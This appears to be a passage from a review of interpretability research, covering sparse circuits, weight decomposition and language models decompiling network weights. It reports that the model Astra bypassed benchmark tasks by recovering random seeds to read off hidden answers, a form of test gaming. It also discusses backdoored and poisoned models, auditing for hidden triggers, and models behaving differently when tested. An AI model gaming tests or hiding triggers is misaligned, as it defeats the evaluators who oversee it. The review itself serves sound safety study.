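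### Networks trained to be easier to read

Researchers can train a network with fewer connections so that it is easier to reverse-engineer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. To find the circuit behind a behaviour, they froze as many of the network's parts as they could at their average values and kept the smallest set that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those they found in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

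One circuit determines whether a piece of quoted text ends with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The attention mechanism then copies the second neuron's value to the position of the closing mark. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections.

Another circuit decides whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over all the text so far. From this mechanism, Gao and colleagues predicted a failure that nobody had seen. The method should fail on long lists, because the average falls as the text gets longer. In simplified form, two opening brackets in 20 pieces of text give the same average, 0.1, as one opening bracket in 10 pieces. When they tested the sparse model, it made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of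 similar ability that they had not taken apart.

Each circuit took about a day of a researcher's work, and Gao and colleagues chose tasks that looked simple. Sparse models take so much compute to train and run that they don't expect them to match the most capable models. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* describes a replication that reproduced the main results but found evidence that the circuits don't match what the full models compute. This could happen because the search looks for a small set of parts that *can* do the task, and the full model may do it differently. The bracket prediction is less open to this objection, since Gao and colleagues tested it on the full model.

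Another approach splits up an ordinary network's weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) gives three conditions for the pieces: they must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. Goodfire argues that studying a network's activity is like reading its thoughts, which doesn't immediately explain the computations that produced them. In May 2026, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey applied a new version of the method to a small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. In their LessWrong summary, they write that it can split up the attention layers, which sparse dictionaries have struggled with, and that the approach is now "more-or-less ready" for models people care about, though they have yet to show that it works on one.

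### Tests with known answers

An explanation can look convincing and still be wrong, so researchers also test their methods on networks whose workings they already know. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers released Tracr, which makes such networks by compiling a program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Researchers can also train a very small network on several simple tasks, so that it must contain a mechanism for each. Apollo Research reports that an early method for splitting up weights largely recovered the mechanisms in three networks of this kind, but needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some mechanisms together.

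Language models can also do the reverse-engineering. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could read a small network's 17,253 weights as text and name the game the network played, without running anything. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) showed that this was easier than it sounds. Each input to the network corresponded to a labelled square on the game board, so three lines of code could turn the first layer into a picture of where things appear. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) points out that some of the results cover thousands of trials while others rest on three or four correct answers.

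Astra can write networks as well as read them, which provides a ground truth. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had Astra write a network that plays the game Breakout, then asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 separately to translate the weights into Python, without letting either run the network. Both found that two units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

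This success is weak evidence about trained networks, because only 815 of the written network's 20,486 weights are nonzero and its units act as simple on/off switches. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) found the same pattern in 21 language-task networks that Takehi's team had released: 99% of their parameters were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small integers or powers of two. Nearly all the weights of a trained network, by contrast, are small irregular numbers. Success on a written network may therefore show only that a method can decompile a program.

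Goworek and colleagues therefore trained networks on three other games and asked Astra to describe them. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts. But it said the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stand there and choose "no action" to hit it. It could work out where things were on the board but missed most of the rules that didn't involve position.

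They also tested whether Astra could find a language model that somebody had tampered with. In each trial it compared two models, or two small add-ons to a model, by reading the weights without running any code. Guessing would be right half the time.

| What somebody had tampered with | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| A model, by adding bad examples throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| A model, by adding bad examples at the end | 7 of 10 |
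| An add-on that always lies or runs a scam | 23 of 32 |
| An add-on with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two effort settings |

Astra never identified the trigger or described what the tampering did. Its reason was wrong even for the ten correct choices in the first row. It noticed that training had changed some rarely used symbols and took them for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish the model produced after the real trigger. An auditor with ordinary software tools might do better.

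### Changing a network and predicting the result

In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave Astra those tools and created 210 tasks in which it had to build, repair, change or analyse small networks. Astra could write its own programs but couldn't train anything, and it could run a network at most 50 times. Many of the tasks require predicting what a change to the network will do.

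| What determines the correct answer | Astra's passes |
|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 |
| The weights and some stated statistical assumptions | 256 of 271 |
| How the network behaves on data that Astra doesn't get | 514 of 742 |

Astra's overall pass rate of 83% means little, because the researchers kept raising the difficulty to find where Astra began to fail. But Astra passed all 478 cases in which a program had written the weights, and 241 of its 243 failures involved trained weights.

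In one written network, six counters ran at different speeds, and the task was to say when each output would start to repeat. That could take more than 10¹³ steps, and a permitted run showed only 1,024, so running the network would not have been enough to find the answer. Astra read the length of each counter's cycle from the weights and calculated the answer with the Chinese remainder theorem. It solved all 20 cases without running the network.

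Astra's failures often came from a single false assumption. In one task, it had to modify a network that recognises 20 breeds of dog and cat so that pairs of similar breeds were merged into single classes. In all ten cases it gave each merged class roughly the average of the two breeds' weights, and failed. If a photograph scores 10 for its own breed and 2 for the similar one, the merged class scores only 6 and loses to another class that scores 7. Taking the larger of the two weights at each position passes in eight of the ten cases. This works because the features entering that layer are never negative, so the merged class always scores at least as high as either breed. When the researchers told Astra only that the features are never negative, it found this rule itself and also passed eight of ten.

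Astra also had to merge two networks that each contained decoys, a group of idle units that the researchers had trained to look active on artificial images. As they strengthened this training, Astra's successes fell from 10 out of 10 attempts to 7, 3 and 2. The weights still contained the information Astra needed, but it looked in the wrong place. Two short programs that kept the units whose weights had changed most solved 29 of the 30 attempts with decoys.

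Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani also had to stop Astra from bypassing the tasks. In some early versions of the tasks, Astra recovered the random numbers used to set a network's initial weights and used them to read off the hidden answers. After they rebuilt those tasks, Astra's score on one fell from four out of five to zero.

Newer models are improving quickly. Astra passed 1 of 15 photograph cases, which were chosen because it had done badly on similar ones, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 14. But all these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and no one has a ground truth for a large network.

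### Can anyone explain a large network?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that mechanistic interpretability is misguided. They think people should study a large network at a higher level, as they do other complex systems. Meteorologists, for example, don't predict the weather by following every molecule. A large network's weights fill terabytes, but researchers want an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a paragraph could replace the weights, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the risky ones.

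Their essay in AI Frontiers also reviews the field's record. One method for highlighting the important parts of an image gave almost the same results after researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random numbers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried it on different text. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months studying a 70-billion-parameter model and found neurons involved in one task, but those neurons worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

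This record is a good reason to distrust an explanation until someone has tested it. The argument that networks are too large to understand is weaker. The size of a weights file is only an upper limit on how much information the network needs, and the circle explanation replaces 200,000 weights with a few lines. An explanation also does not have to fit in one person's head. Nobody holds all of Windows in mind, but its programmers can look up the part they need. Much of a language model's file probably consists of separate facts, which would make a complete account very long without making each part hard to follow.

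They make their case more strongly by quoting the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who remarked that if simple rules existed for recognising a pedestrian in an image, programmers would have solved the problem long ago. The handwriting test by Goworek and colleagues supports him. Astra used its general knowledge of digit shapes to write networks that recognise handwritten digits, and they were right only about 50% of the time. A trained network of the same design was right 97% of the time. Astra couldn't state what the trained network had learned as a short set of rules, and any faithful explanation might have to be long and untidy.

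Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* starts from the opposite assumption, that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. The addition network supports this for one small task, but doesn't show that it holds in general. Researchers who split up weights can reply that the failures Hendrycks and Hiscott list mostly concern methods that study activity, so better methods might succeed, but this remains to be shown.

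Nanda, who led the work on the addition network and now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has become less hopeful. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead, because he saw no way to understand deeply and reliably what an AI is thinking. His team has turned to narrower questions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a measurable task that stands in for a real safety goal, trying the simplest methods on it, and designing new ones only if those fail. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model can tell that someone is testing it. In that work, steering (pushing the network's activity in a chosen direction) worked better than more complex methods.

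Hendrycks and Hiscott similarly recommend working with broad patterns of activity and steering them. The main remaining disagreement is whether detailed research is still worth funding. A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would be useful. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers have to beat simple baselines on a chosen measure, the work that survives will be whatever improves the measure, whether or not it produces understanding. This is a fair warning, but researchers who aim at understanding also need a way to find out when they are wrong, and the best results so far all included a test.

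### How much explanation does safety need?

Developers can learn a lot about a model by observing what it does. Barez and colleagues warn that this may fail to catch a model that behaves well in tests but differently elsewhere. Examining the model's internals could help, and for many purposes a developer needs to answer only one question, such as whether the model recognises that it is in a test.

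If an investigator claims that a certain phrase makes a model misbehave, anyone can check by typing the phrase, whether or not the investigator understood the rest of the model's billions of weights. A claim that no such phrase exists is much harder to confirm, because others have to know how likely the investigator's method was to find one.

Suppose 10 models in 100 have a hidden trigger, and an audit flags 90% of those and 10% of the clean ones. It passes 81 clean models and 1 with a trigger, so a model that passes has about a 1% chance of having a trigger, down from 10% before the audit. If the audit is no better than guessing, as Astra's reading of the add-ons with hidden triggers apparently was, it passes 45 clean models and 5 with triggers, and the chance stays at 10%. The audit report might look equally thorough in both cases.

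A complete explanation of the model would make this calculation unnecessary, but nobody has one for a model that people use. Developers can instead measure the audit's error rates by hiding triggers in some models and asking investigators to find them. Those rates apply only if the planted triggers are as hard to find as the real ones. Training may hide a mechanism in ways that nobody thought to plant. A method that always works on ordinary networks can also fail badly on a network trained to mislead it, as happened with the decoys.
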